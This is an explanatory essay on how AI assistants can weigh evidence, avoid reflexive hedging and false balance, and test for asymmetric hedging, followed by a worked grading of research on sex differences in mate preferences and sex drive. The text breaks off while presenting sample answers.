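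Suppose an assistant tells a parent, "Cutting back on social media relieves depression, so you should limit your teenager's use." Its source is the analysis of 35 experiments that restricted some participants' use. The causal verb is justified because the studies were experiments, and the present tense is justified because there were many of them. But the sentence overstates the size of the effect, which was small on average, and it applies the finding too broadly, since most of the experiments involved people of college age. The advice isn't justified either, because it depends on whether the finding extends to teenagers, which is untested, and on what else the teenager would lose. A corrected answer would claim only a slight benefit for young adults, say that the evidence for teenagers is weak, and leave out the advice.

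## Hedging, balance and expert disagreement

An assistant that tries to avoid overclaiming may hedge reflexively or list every position on a disputed question without assessing them. To be useful, it has to decide when to present several positions and when to say which is better supported.

### Evidence, experts or even-handedness

If a user asks whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment, the assistant could report what the studies found, report what most economists think, or set out the arguments on each side and let the user decide. There is a good case for each approach.

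If the assistant follows the evidence, users can check its reasons. It can also respond to a retraction or a large replication as soon as one appears, while experts may take years to change their minds. The main objection is that models have not yet shown that they grade evidence well. In the tests by Lu and by Fu and colleagues, models did at best modestly better than a program that always gave the most common grade.

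A model that follows expert opinion relies much less on its own grading of the evidence. Koehler (2016) points out in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* that most people lack the time, knowledge and access to evaluate the evidence themselves. Specialists also know things that papers leave out, such as which datasets are unreliable. And a majority of experts can be much more reliable than a single expert. If 101 experts each have a 60% chance of being right and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But experts who share an assumption tend to be wrong together, and if they are always wrong together, the majority is no more reliable than one expert.

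The main argument for even-handedness is scale. Different columnists make different mistakes about the minimum wage, but an assistant gives roughly the same answer to everyone who asks, so its errors don't cancel out. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public rules for model behaviour, adds that forming opinions is a core part of human autonomy and that an assistant should help humanity rather than shape it. Users may prefer neutrality too. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research in which users overwhelmingly perceived a left-leaning slant in some popular models, and more of them trusted answers from models prompted to be neutral. But trust is a poor measure of accuracy, and an assistant that treats a weak empirical claim as equal to a strong one also influences public debate, by favouring the weak claim.

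These standards conflict less once the assistant has split the question into claims, because it can then ask what people disagree about.

| Reason for the disagreement | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|
| People value the outcomes differently | Set out the main positions without choosing one |
| The studies conflict or are weak | Explain what supports each position, and say which is ahead if one is |
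| Most of the good evidence points one way, but some informed people dissent | State the better-supported position first, then the dissenters' best argument and how much it should count |
| The evidence is overwhelming | State the claim plainly |

### What developers ask for

The *Model Spec* has separate rules for factual and moral questions. On factual questions, the assistant should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On most moral questions, it should give context without taking a stance, but it should say clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong. When a topic has several perspectives, it should present the strongest arguments for each and give each attention in proportion to how widely it is accepted and how well the evidence supports it.

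OpenAI also warns against too much caution. If there is no valid opposing perspective, the assistant should answer directly, without "false neutrality or excessive qualifications". It should never avoid a topic only because it is controversial, since refusing to discuss it is itself a kind of agenda. Thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec* reports that the first version of the Model Spec, from 2024, had a default called "Don't try to change anyone's mind". The 2025 version still tells the assistant not to try to persuade the user, but allows it to explain that a theory has no factual support.

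OpenAI's rules on balance are clearest in easy cases, such as whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, which is one of its examples of a question that needs no balance. Contested findings are harder because a claim can be widely accepted without being well supported, and OpenAI does not specify whether acceptance or evidence should count for more. If most of the public believes a claim that good studies contradict, an assistant could justify giving that claim either a lot of space or very little.

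OpenAI's guidance on uncertainty has a similar gap. It ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The order alone does not show when to hedge. Suppose the outcomes are worth 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, and the assistant's answer has a probability p of being right. The expected scores are:

confident answer: 4p

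hedged answer: 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p

no answer: 2

All three expected scores are equal at p = 50%. Above that a confident answer is best, and below it silence is best, so the assistant should never hedge. If a confident wrong answer instead loses 4 points, the expected score for a confident answer becomes 8p − 4, and hedging is best when p is between 50% and 83%. Whether hedging is worthwhile depends on how much worse a confident error is than a hedged one. This fits OpenAI's advice to express uncertainty more explicitly when a wrong answer could do serious harm.

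The ranking concerns the assistant's doubt about its own answer, not weaknesses in the research. OpenAI's list of causes of uncertainty includes outdated knowledge and unpredictable events but does not mention badly run studies. OpenAI also asks models not to quantify their uncertainty with percentages or confidence intervals unless someone requests it. An assistant can reasonably read this as a rule about its own confidence and still report a study's confidence interval.

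OpenAI revised the rules in December 2025 and August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The notes list no change to the objectivity rules, but the August update clarified how an assistant should handle false or unsupported premises. That matters for questions such as "Why does social media cause depression?", which take the disputed claim for granted. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI describes truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that only explicit instructions can override, and acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the rules.

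Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, compares Claude's role to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant. By default, Claude should give balanced information on genuinely contested questions and not volunteer opinions on divisive issues. But this reticence applies mainly when informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. When the evidence is clear, Claude should generally say so plainly, even if some people find the answer unwelcome. Claude should also be calibrated about its confidence, and the constitution says that seeking the truth can mean disagreeing with experts.

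In an earlier post, *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025), Anthropic asks for several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking. The post does not specify whose consensus counts, and a few prominent dissenters can end a consensus without producing any new evidence. The constitution's test, whether the evidence is clear, is better for empirical claims because it does not give a position more space just for having loud supporters.

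### An empirical claim with political overtones

In one of OpenAI's examples of how the rules apply to a sensitive fact, a user asks for average scores on the SAT, an American college admission test, by ethnicity and parental education. OpenAI counts a refusal as a violation. Its approved answer gives the 2024 averages, including 1228 for Asian students and 1083 for white students, and adds that the differences reflect many interacting factors, including socioeconomic status and access to good education.

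The averages need no hedge, since they come from the organisation that runs the test. The closing note is harder to defend because, although it sounds cautious, it makes a causal claim without indicating how much each factor contributes or how strong the evidence is. The phrase "a complex interplay of factors" would also fit almost any difference between two groups. The assistant would be more informative if it explained that the averages cover only students who took the test and do not show what caused the gap. If the user then asked about causes, the assistant could grade each proposed explanation separately.

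In another example, a user asks whether the government should raise taxes on the wealthy. The approved answer has one paragraph on benefits, such as revenue, and one on possible drawbacks, such as lower investment. The choice depends on values, so the assistant is right not to make it. But the effects on revenue and investment are empirical questions, and the answer omits how large each effect is and how well research supports it. Under OpenAI's rule on proportionate attention, a fuller answer would grade both effects and leave the user to weigh them.

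### What two-sided answers do to readers

False balance means presenting two positions as equally supported when they are not. The concern came from journalism, where reporters often quote one expert from each side. Koehler tested whether this practice misleads readers even when they have accurate figures on what experts think.

Participants saw a table showing how many experts on a panel were positive, neutral or negative. The experts were film critics judging a film in some experiments and economists judging a statement about policy in others. One group saw only the table. Another also read two real comments, one from an expert on each side, and Koehler made clear how the comments had been chosen. Some panels largely agreed and others were divided. Participants rated how much the experts agreed.

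A reader who understood the table had no reason to change this rating after reading the comments. But people who read the comments perceived less agreement overall and distinguished less clearly between united and divided panels. They were also less likely to think that experts agreed enough on the high-consensus issues to guide government policy. Pacific Standard's *Consensus Is No Match for False Balance* reports that these readers were about one-third less likely to believe there was a consensus.

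Koehler suggests several explanations but does not test which is right. People may fail to discount a comment even when they know someone picked it because it was unusual. Two opposing comments may also make readers think experts are more evenly split, or create a general feeling of uncertainty.

This is good evidence that adding "most experts disagree" to a two-sided answer does not fully correct the impression such an answer gives. The evidence from news articles is less consistent. In several studies of the discredited link between vaccines and autism, readers of balanced articles perceived more disagreement among experts, but Koehler describes mixed results from two studies on other topics. Northwestern University (2022) reports a later study in which false balance led people to doubt the scientific consensus on climate change.

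Koehler measured what people thought experts believed, not people's own beliefs, and correcting their impression of expert opinion does not always change those beliefs. *The "Gateway Belief" illusion* cites experiments in which telling people about the scientific consensus on climate change did not change their beliefs or their support for policies, though it does not assess the whole literature. An assistant should describe expert opinion accurately whether or not doing so changes anyone's mind.

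The short comments used in these experiments didn't explain why most experts rejected the minority view. An assistant that mentions a dissenting position should explain what evidence the dissenters rely on and why it has or hasn't persuaded others. Developers would need to test whether this prevents the distortion. They should also watch for the opposite error, where an assistant presents only the majority view of a divided field and gives a false impression of consensus.

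### When expert opinion is a poor guide

Expert opinion is useful only if experts are willing to share it. For *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* (2024), Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues interviewed 41 professors to identify conclusions the field treats as taboo, then surveyed 470 professors about ten of those conclusions. One was that men and women have different psychological characteristics because of evolution. The dispute over this conclusion also affects research on mating preferences.

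For each of the ten conclusions, some of the professors were 100% certain it was true and others were 100% certain it was false. Those who were more confident that the taboo conclusions were true reported more self-censorship. Tenured professors, who are hard to fire, reported as much self-censorship and fear of consequences as untenured ones.

Public statements could therefore make these conclusions seem less widely accepted than they are. The size of the distortion depends on how much less often one side speaks. If believers speak with probability a and sceptics with probability b, then

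apparent odds = true odds × (a/b)

Suppose a field is evenly split on a claim, and 30% of believers speak publicly compared with 60% of sceptics. Believers will make up a third of the people who speak, so an assistant that counted public statements would wrongly report a two-to-one majority against the claim.

By the same formula, an evenly split field would look 97% opposed only if believers were about 32 times less likely to speak than sceptics. Self-censorship is therefore a weak reason to dismiss near-unanimity on a taboo topic, though it is a good reason to distrust a modest majority. Journals and hiring committees could add to the effect if they also filter out believers. But even three stages that each halved believers' relative chance of being heard would produce only an eightfold distortion, far short of 32.

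The survey does not show which conclusions are true. Professors who say they hold back their views could be wrong about the evidence, and those who chose to answer may not be typical. The survey also wasn't limited to specialists in the topics it covered, and a psychologist who studies memory may know little about the causes of sex differences. When an assistant reports expert opinion on a sensitive topic, it should look for anonymous surveys of people who study that topic, preferably with questions about narrow claims.

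The case for deferring to experts by default is still strong. An assistant that discounted them whenever a topic was taboo would be easy to mislead, because supporters of almost any rejected idea can claim that others secretly agree with them. Its own grading of the evidence may also be worse than the experts' judgement, even if some experts keep quiet. It should depart from a clear expert majority only when it can name the reason, such as a large preregistered study that the experts overlooked in their statement. It should then tell the user what most experts think and why the evidence supports a different conclusion.

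### Recognising reflexive hedging

An evaluator can check whether a hedge is reflexive by asking whether it would need to change if the evidence were much stronger or pointed the other way. "Every child is different" is reflexive because it could stay the same whatever the evidence showed, while "The experiments lasted only a few weeks" would be false if they had lasted two years.

Vague phrases such as "more research is needed" and "this is a complex issue" are another warning sign, because they do not identify a weakness that anyone could check or fix. An assistant that has graded the evidence can usually replace such a phrase with its main reason for doubt, or delete it if there isn't one.

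On sensitive topics, an assistant may need to state its doubts more prominently, because an error could hurt someone, and to explain that group averages don't describe individuals, because people often misread them that way. But the certainty grade should stay the same. If an assistant warns that two groups overlap when it discusses personality, it should give the same warning about an equally large difference in reaction time. The warning is more useful if it includes the size of the overlap.

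Some hedges appear only when a finding points in an unwelcome direction, and readers can't detect this from a single answer. People show the same pattern when they judge findings. In *Reactions to male-favouring versus female-favouring sex differences* (2021), Stewart-Williams and colleagues gave 492 Western participants a made-up popular science article reporting either that one sex draws better or that one sex lies more. The researchers varied which sex the finding favoured.

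On average, both men and women judged findings less important, less credible, and more offensive, harmful and upsetting when the difference favoured men than when it favoured women. The results were similar among 336 participants in Southeast Asia. Participants had wrongly expected men to prefer findings that favoured men.

Prior beliefs could explain some of the difference in credibility, since someone who already thinks men lie more has a reason to doubt an article that reports the opposite. They explain the ratings of harm and offence less convincingly. Models learn from human writing and often from human ratings, so they could pick up the same asymmetry, but the experiment did not test models.

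### The mirrored-question test

Developers can look for this asymmetry by asking a model the same question twice, reversing only the direction of the finding. OpenAI's fairness rules include a simple version, where the assistant must give the same score to identical proofs by students named Mike and Maria. With research findings, the evidence must also be identical, because real findings that favour men and women may rest on studies of different quality, and a difference in hedging could then be correct. Developers can avoid this problem by inventing a study with a sample size, a design and an effect, then swapping only the sexes.

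The test should also vary the strength of the evidence, because a model that hedges everything will treat both directions equally. The table shows invented results for two models. Each figure is the share of answers in which the model hedged its conclusion.

| Invented study | Model A, strong evidence | Model A, weak evidence | Model B, strong evidence | Model B, weak evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
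| Favours women | 20% | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Favours men | 70% | 85% | 90% | 90% |

Model A adjusts its hedging to the evidence when a finding favours women, but it hedges most findings that favour men even when the evidence is strong. Model B would pass a test that only compared findings favouring women with findings favouring men, but its hedging doesn't depend on the strength of the evidence. A good model would have similar figures in both rows and much higher figures for weak evidence than for strong evidence.

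The test needs many pairs because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose a developer runs 100 pairs with strong evidence, and in 30 of them the model hedges only one version. If direction made no difference, about 15 of the 30 hedges would fall on each side. A split of 22 to 8 or more uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. The developer should also use many topics and mix harmless traits with sensitive ones, because prior plausibility could explain a difference on any single topic.

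### Measurements in recent models

The closest published tests measure political bias. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, with each pair requesting the same task from opposing political viewpoints. A model graded whether the two responses were equally helpful and whether they acknowledged opposing views. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were almost equally even-handed, at 95% and 94% of pairs, but Opus acknowledged opposing views in 46% of responses and Sonnet in only 28%. Both models have successors, so the figures are more useful for showing what the test can detect than for describing Claude today.

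OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) reports an internal test of the company's models. The test used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with each topic framed from five political perspectives, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Says GPT-5 Cuts Political Bias by 30% in Internal Tests*. An automated grader scored the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, escalating charged language, expressing personal political opinions, covering the sides unequally and refusing without good reason. GPT-5 scored about 30% lower on bias than GPT-4o and o3. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* adds that the models stayed close to objective on neutral or slightly slanted prompts but showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. An assistant may therefore describe the same evidence differently when the user's question is emotionally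 charged.

The five faults don't include unnecessary hedging. Scoring unequal coverage as a fault could even encourage false balance if the grader can't tell when the evidence favors one side. Neither company's test varied the strength of the evidence while keeping the topic fixed, so neither can show whether a model adds qualifications regardless of the evidence.

OpenAI said in its March 2026 release notes that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced unnecessary caveats and overly declarative phrasing. To tell whether such an update makes a model better at reporting evidence, a developer would have to check that hedges became rarer on well-supported claims and stayed in place on weak ones, which a count of caveats would not show.

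## Worked example: sex differences in mating behaviour

In the question "Do men and women want different things in a partner?", "want" can refer to the ideal partner people describe on a questionnaire, the people they feel attracted to when they first meet, or the person they choose to live with. Evidence about one of these does not settle the others. People who ask often also want to know whether men want sex more than women do and why any differences exist, so an assistant has to grade the evidence on those questions too.

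Most of these claims are descriptive, so under the earlier grading rules, evidence from good surveys starts at high. Evidence for causal claims starts at low, because nobody can randomly assign people to be male or female.

### What people say they want

The best-known evidence comes from a survey of over 10,000 people in 37 cultures, published by the psychologist David Buss in 1989. *Sex Differences in Mate Preferences Across 45 Countries* (Walter, Conroy-Beam and colleagues, 2020) recounts the main findings. Women rated "good financial prospects" as more important than men did in 36 of the 37 cultures, and men rated "good looks" as more important than women did in 34. On average, women wanted an older spouse and men a younger one. Both sexes ranked kindness and intelligence highest.

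Walter and colleagues then collected new data from 14,399 people in 45 countries and preregistered their analysis. Participants described an ideal long-term partner by rating five traits from 1 to 7. The values in the last two columns of the table come from the conversion formulas given earlier.

| Trait | Women's average | Men's average | Difference (d) | Probability of superiority | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
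| Kindness | 6.23 | 6.12 | 0.12, women higher | 53% | 95% |
| Health | 6.10 | 6.00 | 0.09, women higher | 53% | 96% |
| Intelligence | 6.03 | 5.92 | 0.12, women higher | 53% | 95% |
| Physical attractiveness | 5.56 | 5.85 | 0.27, men higher | 58% | 89% |
| Financial prospects | 5.48 | 5.11 | 0.30, women higher | 58% | 88% |

Both sexes asked for more kindness, health and intelligence than looks or money. *Sex differences in sexual attraction for aesthetics, resources and personality across age* reports a similar pattern, with both sexes prioritising traits in broadly the same order. Women did rate income, trust and several other traits about 9 to 14 points higher than men did on a 100-point scale.

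Women asked for better financial prospects than men did in all 45 countries, with differences from 0.12 in Spain to 0.56 in China. Men asked for better looks on average, but this difference was less consistent. It reached 0.50 in Brazil, while in China women asked for very slightly better looks than men did (0.07). Walter and colleagues call both differences universal, but an assistant should say that the difference in looks holds "on average across countries".

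There is high-certainty evidence that these average differences exist. The two surveys took place decades apart and asked different questions. Buss asked how important each trait was, so a low rating for money could come from someone who didn't care about it or from someone who preferred a partner of modest means. Walter and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by asking how much of each trait the ideal partner would have, and found the same differences in preferences for looks and money.

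The sizes of the differences are less certain. Half of the participants were 25 or younger. Also, a single question measured each trait, so random error has probably made the differences look smaller than they are.

People who want to stress how different the sexes are can cite a much larger number, the Mahalanobis distance (D), which measures how far apart two groups are on several traits at once. Across the five traits, D averaged 0.73, which corresponds to an overlap of about 72%. An earlier analysis of 18 preferences in Buss's data found a D of 1.46, or an overlap of about 47%. But adding a trait can raise the true D and never lower it, so the figure partly depends on how many traits a study measures. More intuitively, a statistical model could correctly guess a participant's sex from the five ratings 63% of the time, compared with 55% for always guessing "woman".

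### Sex drive

The difference in sex drive is larger. *Sex Drive* (Frankenbach, Weber and colleagues, 2022) pooled 211 studies with 621,463 participants. It defined sex drive as a person's average sexual motivation over time, and measured it by how often people think about sex, feel sexual desire and masturbate. Men scored higher on average (g = 0.69, 95% interval 0.58 to 0.81). The difference was 0.76 for thoughts, 0.58 for desire and 0.75 for masturbation.

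Men may exaggerate their interest in sex, and women may understate theirs. To estimate this bias, the researchers used questions on which the true averages should be nearly equal. When a man and a woman have sex, each gains a partner, so heterosexual men and women should report about the same average number of partners if everyone answers accurately and the samples are representative. But men reported more partners and more one-night stands. The average difference across four such measures was 0.15, and subtracting that from 0.69 leaves 0.54.

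| | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Difference (g) | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| A random man has a stronger sex drive than a random woman | 69% | 65% |
| Overlap | 73% | 79% |
| Women with a stronger sex drive than the average man | 24% | 29% |

(The paper gives the adjusted overlap as 78%, probably because it starts from an unrounded figure.)

Frankenbach and colleagues treat 0.54 as a lower bound, because people may misreport their number of partners more than their sexual thoughts. That is plausible, but the true difference could also be below 0.54 if women are more reluctant to admit to masturbating than to having had a partner. The bias would have to be more than four times as large as they estimate to explain the whole difference.

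The direction of the difference has high certainty because only 17 of 612 results pointed the other way and the researchers found no sign of publication bias. The size depends heavily on what participants were asked. The difference in strength of desire was only 0.09 for romantic situations but 0.67 for the moment of first seeing an attractive person. The difference in frequency of sexual thoughts was 0.82 when the question concerned someone outside the current relationship and 0.57 when it mentioned no partner. An assistant that says men have "a stronger sex drive" should explain what the studies measured.

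The psychologists Terri Conley and Ariel Yang disputed how to interpret the result. They argued, among other things, that women's sexual experiences are generally worse than men's, which could reduce how much women want sex. In *Gender differences in sex drive* (2024), Frankenbach's team agreed that this could partly explain the difference. They also accepted that the practical impact of the difference is largely unknown, and that social conditions may matter even though the factors they tested did not change the result. But they denied presenting the difference as biologically determined.

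The two sides disagree mainly about causes and framing. Even if bad experiences explained the whole difference in reported sex drive, men would still report a stronger drive on average. An assistant can state the difference firmly without committing to a cause.

### Attraction to people they have met

A stated preference may not predict whom someone likes in person. Eastwick and Finkel, in *Sex Differences in Mate Preferences Revisited*, tested this with 163 students at an American university. The students first rated how much looks and earning prospects mattered to them. Each then met 9 to 13 potential partners on speed-dates and rated them. Over the next month, the students answered up to ten questionnaires about their matches and other people they were interested in.

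On the first questionnaires, the students showed the usual sex differences. Men gave more importance to looks than women did (d = 0.55), and women gave more importance to earning prospects (d = 0.35). The differences disappeared when the researchers examined what predicted romantic interest in actual people. The table shows the correlation between a potential partner's perceived traits and the participant's interest.

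| Trait and setting | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Looks, speed-dates | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Looks, people met elsewhere | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Earning prospects, speed-dates | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Earning prospects, people met elsewhere | 0.16 | 0.18 |

None of the differences between men and women was significant. The result was similar when the researchers used other speed-daters' ratings of the same people, outside ratings of their photographs, or the average income of their home towns.

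One study of this size can't rule out a modest difference. A calculation from the published p-values suggests that men's correlation for looks could plausibly exceed women's by about 0.1. The participants were also about 20 years old and attended the same university, so their earning prospects may not have varied much.

Other studies that Eastwick and Finkel review gave mixed results. In a speed-dating study of graduate students, looks influenced men's choices more than women's, but ambition influenced both equally. On an online dating site, men with higher incomes received more messages, while women's incomes made no difference. People on a dating site choose from profiles before they meet, so stated preferences may matter more at that stage.

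In 2014, Eastwick, Finkel and two colleagues published a meta-analysis of research on attraction and relationships. Romantic evaluations correlated with a partner's looks at about 0.40 and with earning prospects at about 0.10 for both sexes, with sex differences of only about 0.03. Critics had two main objections. Norman Li and colleagues argued in 2013 that speed-dating events seldom include people who are very unattractive or very low in status, and found the traditional sex differences when they added such people. A preference can have little effect among acceptable candidates and still determine who gets rejected at the start. Andrea Meltzer and colleagues followed newlyweds in four studies and found that a spouse's looks predicted husbands' satisfaction better than wives'.

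*A worldwide test of the predictive validity of ideal partner preference matching* (Eastwick, Sparks and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent test, covering 10,358 people in 43 countries. It was a registered report, so the journal reviewed the plan before the data were collected. The researchers compared people's stated preferences with their revealed preferences, meaning how strongly a trait predicted their evaluations of actual partners.

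Both sexes underestimated how much looks mattered to them, and women did so by more. Men also underestimated how much a partner's earning potential mattered to them, while women overestimated it. These errors make men and women look more different on questionnaires than in their reactions to real partners.

Stated ideals still had some predictive value. People evaluated a partner more positively when the partner's profile across 35 traits matched their ideals (β = 0.19, where β is the change in evaluation, in standard deviations, for each standard deviation increase in matching). Accounting for traits that people generally want reduced the effect to 0.11. For single traits it averaged only 0.04, so whether someone says looks matter reveals little about how much a partner's looks will affect them.

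Whether men and women want partners of different ages can depend on which of the three meanings of "want" is used. Buss found that women said they wanted an older spouse, and most couples fit that preference. In Walter and colleagues' survey, women's partners were on average 2.4 years older than them, and men's partners were 2.3 years younger. *No gender differences in attraction to young partners* (Eastwick, Finkel and colleagues, 2025) covers 4,500 blind dates between people seeking a long-term partner. Participants were slightly more attracted to younger dates, and UC Davis reports that this was equally true of men and women.

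The tests were preregistered, and the participants were much older than the usual students, averaging 46.8 years according to Bluewin's *Women and men prefer younger people on blind dates*. But Nation's *Both men and women prefer younger mates, new study finds* notes that the researchers did not check which dates led to relationships. The age gap in couples could arise before a first date, if people use stated age limits to decide whom to meet, or afterwards, when they decide whom to keep seeing. An assistant can report that women on blind dates were slightly more attracted to younger men, but it should not conclude that women generally choose younger partners.

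### Offers of casual sex

In 1978 and 1982, the psychologists Russell Clark and Elaine Hatfield had students approach strangers of the other sex on a Florida campus. About half of the men and half of the women agreed to a date that night. When the stranger proposed sex instead, about 70% of the men agreed and none of the women did. Only 32 women received that proposal across the two experiments, so women's true acceptance rate could have been as high as about 9%. A Danish field experiment published in 2010, with 389 participants, again found that men were more likely to accept.

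The experiments are good evidence about what happens when a stranger proposes sex in public, but weaker evidence that women want casual sex less than men do, because a woman who refuses may be worried about violence, her reputation or bad sex. Conley tested some of these explanations in 2011 by asking people to imagine different offers. People who expected the proposer to be better in bed were more likely to say they would accept, and the sex difference disappeared when the proposer was an attractive celebrity. But imagining an offer from a celebrity carries no risk, so these answers don't establish what people would do if they received one.

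PsyPost's *When society isn't judging, women's sex drive rivals men's* describes an experiment in which participants thought they could meet people for sex. Out of ten candidates, women chose slightly fewer than three on average and men slightly more than three. This suggests the setting explains much of the difference in Clark and Hatfield's results. But the headline is too strong, because the number of candidates someone chooses on one occasion is a poor measure of sex drive, and the meta-analysis of 211 studies found a substantial difference on more direct measures.

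An assistant can therefore state with high certainty that men accept such offers from strangers more often than women in the settings tested. It can state only with low certainty that this is because men want casual sex more, although the difference in sex drive makes that a plausible part of the explanation.

### A claim that weakened: disease and the value of looks

Some researchers have proposed that people care more about a partner's looks where infectious disease is common, because good looks may be a sign of resistance to disease. Two papers, from 1993 and 2006, supported this idea, and the later one reported the same pattern for health and intelligence.

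Both papers analysed Buss's 1989 data, so they were not independent tests. An assistant that judged the evidence by the number of papers would have overstated its strength. The same problem affects other claims in this field, because several influential studies of differences between countries reanalysed that dataset.

Walter and colleagues tested the claim on their new data with three measures of disease. None significantly predicted how attractive people wanted an ideal partner to be. The estimates ranged from −0.01 to 0.05 standard deviations for each standard deviation of disease, and the standard errors make an effect much above 0.1 unlikely. One measure was associated with a stronger preference for health (0.20, p = 0.002), but the other two were not. All three were associated with a stronger preference for financial prospects, which the theory had not predicted. With controls for national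 income, latitude, region and religion, disease did not significantly predict any of the preferences.

The new survey asked its questions differently and took place almost 30 years later, so the original pattern may have been real at the time. But the pattern did not appear in this larger, preregistered test, so the general claim has very low certainty. The average sex differences in preferences for looks and money did reappear in the new survey, so an assistant should not dismiss Buss's whole study because one later finding based on it failed to replicate.

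### Evolution and social roles

The evolutionary account starts from the fact that women must invest more than men in having a child, because of pregnancy and breastfeeding. Its supporters argue that women therefore evolved to place more value on partners who could provide resources, and men on signs of fertility, such as youth and good looks. They expect both sexes to value kindness, intelligence and health.

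According to the biosocial role account, developed by Alice Eagly and Wendy Wood, physical differences led men and women to do different work. Men's upper-body strength and women's childbearing made some divisions of labour more efficient, and the roles that men dominated brought more status. Men and women then developed different preferences in response to what their societies expected of them. If women have less access to money of their own, for example, a partner's income matters more to them. This account also starts from biology, so "nature versus nurture" is a poor description of the dispute.

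The table compares the predictions that Walter and colleagues tested with what they found.

| Pattern | Evolutionary account | Biosocial role account | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women ask for more money and men for better looks | Predicted | Predicted where the sexes are unequal | Found on average |
| Differences in preferences are smaller in more equal countries | No prediction | Predicted | 1 of 30 tests significant |
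| Age gaps between partners are smaller in more equal countries | No prediction | Predicted | 6 of 6 tests significant |
| People value looks, intelligence and health more where disease is common | Predicted | No prediction | Not supported |

No country has complete equality, so both accounts predict some average sex difference almost everywhere. Because they predict it about equally well, finding such a difference gives little reason to favour either account over the other.

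The tests of gender equality are more informative. If equality had no effect, one or two of the 30 tests of preferences would be significant by chance. But the lack of significant results is not good evidence that equality makes no difference to the preference for money. With the combined measure, the sex difference in that preference shrank by 0.05 for each standard deviation increase in equality, with an interval of roughly −0.01 to 0.11. On that estimate, a country two standard deviations above average in equality would have a difference of 0.20 instead of 0.30. For looks, the estimated change was almost zero, which is harder for the biosocial account to explain.

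Earlier results also depended on the method. Eagly and Wood found that equality reduced the sex difference when people ranked the importance of a partner's earning capacity, but not when they rated it. *Are Sex Differences in Preferences for Physical Attractiveness and Good Earning Capacity* again found the average sex differences but only unconvincing evidence that they are smaller in more equal countries.

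The biosocial account fits the data on actual partners' ages better. Both men and women had partners closer to their own age in more equal countries, on all six measures of equality. The measures overlap a great deal, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than six independent confirmations would be. More equal countries also differ from less equal ones in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that equality caused the smaller age gaps.

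Neither account has so far explained much of the variation in preferences between countries. The ratio of men to women may also influence them. *Sex differences in human mate preferences vary across sex ratios* reports that the sex difference in how much people valued money relative to other traits was larger where men were more numerous. This may be because women can be choosier when they have more potential partners.

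Another problem is that most research on this subject has heterosexual women rate men and heterosexual men rate women, so a difference between their answers could come from the sex of the person answering or the sex of the partner. *Deconfounding Sex and Sex of Partner in Mate-Preference Research* (Coventry, Mixner and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by asking 442 Americans attracted to both sexes to describe an ideal male partner and an ideal female partner.

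Men wanted better-looking partners than women did (by 0.28 standard deviations) and younger ones, regardless of the partner's sex. The pattern was different for financial resources, shown here as average ratings on a scale from 0 to 10.

| | Ideal male partner | Ideal female partner |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 6.23 | 5.91 |
| Men | 6.13 | 5.82 |

Both men and women wanted more resources in a male partner than in a female one, by about 0.3 points. The usual finding that women want richer partners may therefore arise partly because people expect men to have more money. This fits the biosocial account well, although an evolved tendency to judge men by their resources could contribute. Preferences for looks and youth depended on the participant's own sex, but this does not show that they evolved, since people also treat boys and girls differently as they grow up. The study was not preregistered,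 and people attracted to both sexes may differ from everyone else.

Expert opinion can't settle the matter either, because the survey of psychology professors described earlier found professors on both sides who were completely certain. For now, an assistant should give low certainty to each account as an explanation of the stated differences.

### The grades

| Claim | Certainty | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
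| Women say they want better financial prospects in a partner than men do, on average | High | Same direction in all 45 countries and in 36 of 37 earlier samples |
| Men say they want better looks in a partner than women do, on average | High | Two large surveys agree, though the size varies by country |
| Men report a stronger sex drive, on average | High | Measured bias is far too small to explain the difference |
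| Looks and earning prospects affect men's and women's attraction to people they have met about equally | Moderate | Most studies agree, but studies of newlyweds and of wider dating pools found differences |
| Both sexes are slightly more attracted to younger people on a first date | Moderate | One large preregistered study of people seeking a long-term partner |
| More men than women accept offers of sex from strangers | High for the settings tested | Very large difference in several field experiments |
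| Men accept more offers because they want casual sex more | Low | Risk, reputation and expected pleasure also differ |
| People value looks more where disease is common | Very low | The pattern did not appear in a larger, preregistered test |
| Partners are closer in age in more equal countries | Moderate | All six measures agree, but they overlap and come from one survey |
| Evolved preferences help explain the stated differences | Low | Social roles could produce many of the same patterns |
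| Social roles help explain the stated differences | Low | Results depend on the preference and the method |

A careful grader could move some of these grades by one level. Someone who gives the newlywed studies more weight might grade the claim about attraction as low, because attraction on a first date may be a poor predictor of satisfaction after several years. The grade for sex drive would fall to moderate if the claim were that the difference is at least 0.5, since the adjusted estimate is only just above that.

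### Three answers

An assistant could overclaim like this:

"Yes. Men are wired to want young, beautiful women, and women are wired to want rich, older men. Studies from every culture prove it. Men also have a much higher sex drive, so couples should expect to fight about sex."

The answer turns small average differences into statements about all men and women. It presents one account of the cause as settled, and it treats the preferences people report on questionnaires as if they were what attracts them in person. The samples don't cover "every culture", and nothing in the research on sex drive supports the prediction about couples fighting.

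A reflexively hedged answer might be:

"This is a complex and sensitive topic. Some studies have found differences, while others have not. Biology, culture and personal experience may all play a role, and everyone is unique. What matters most is what you and your partner want."

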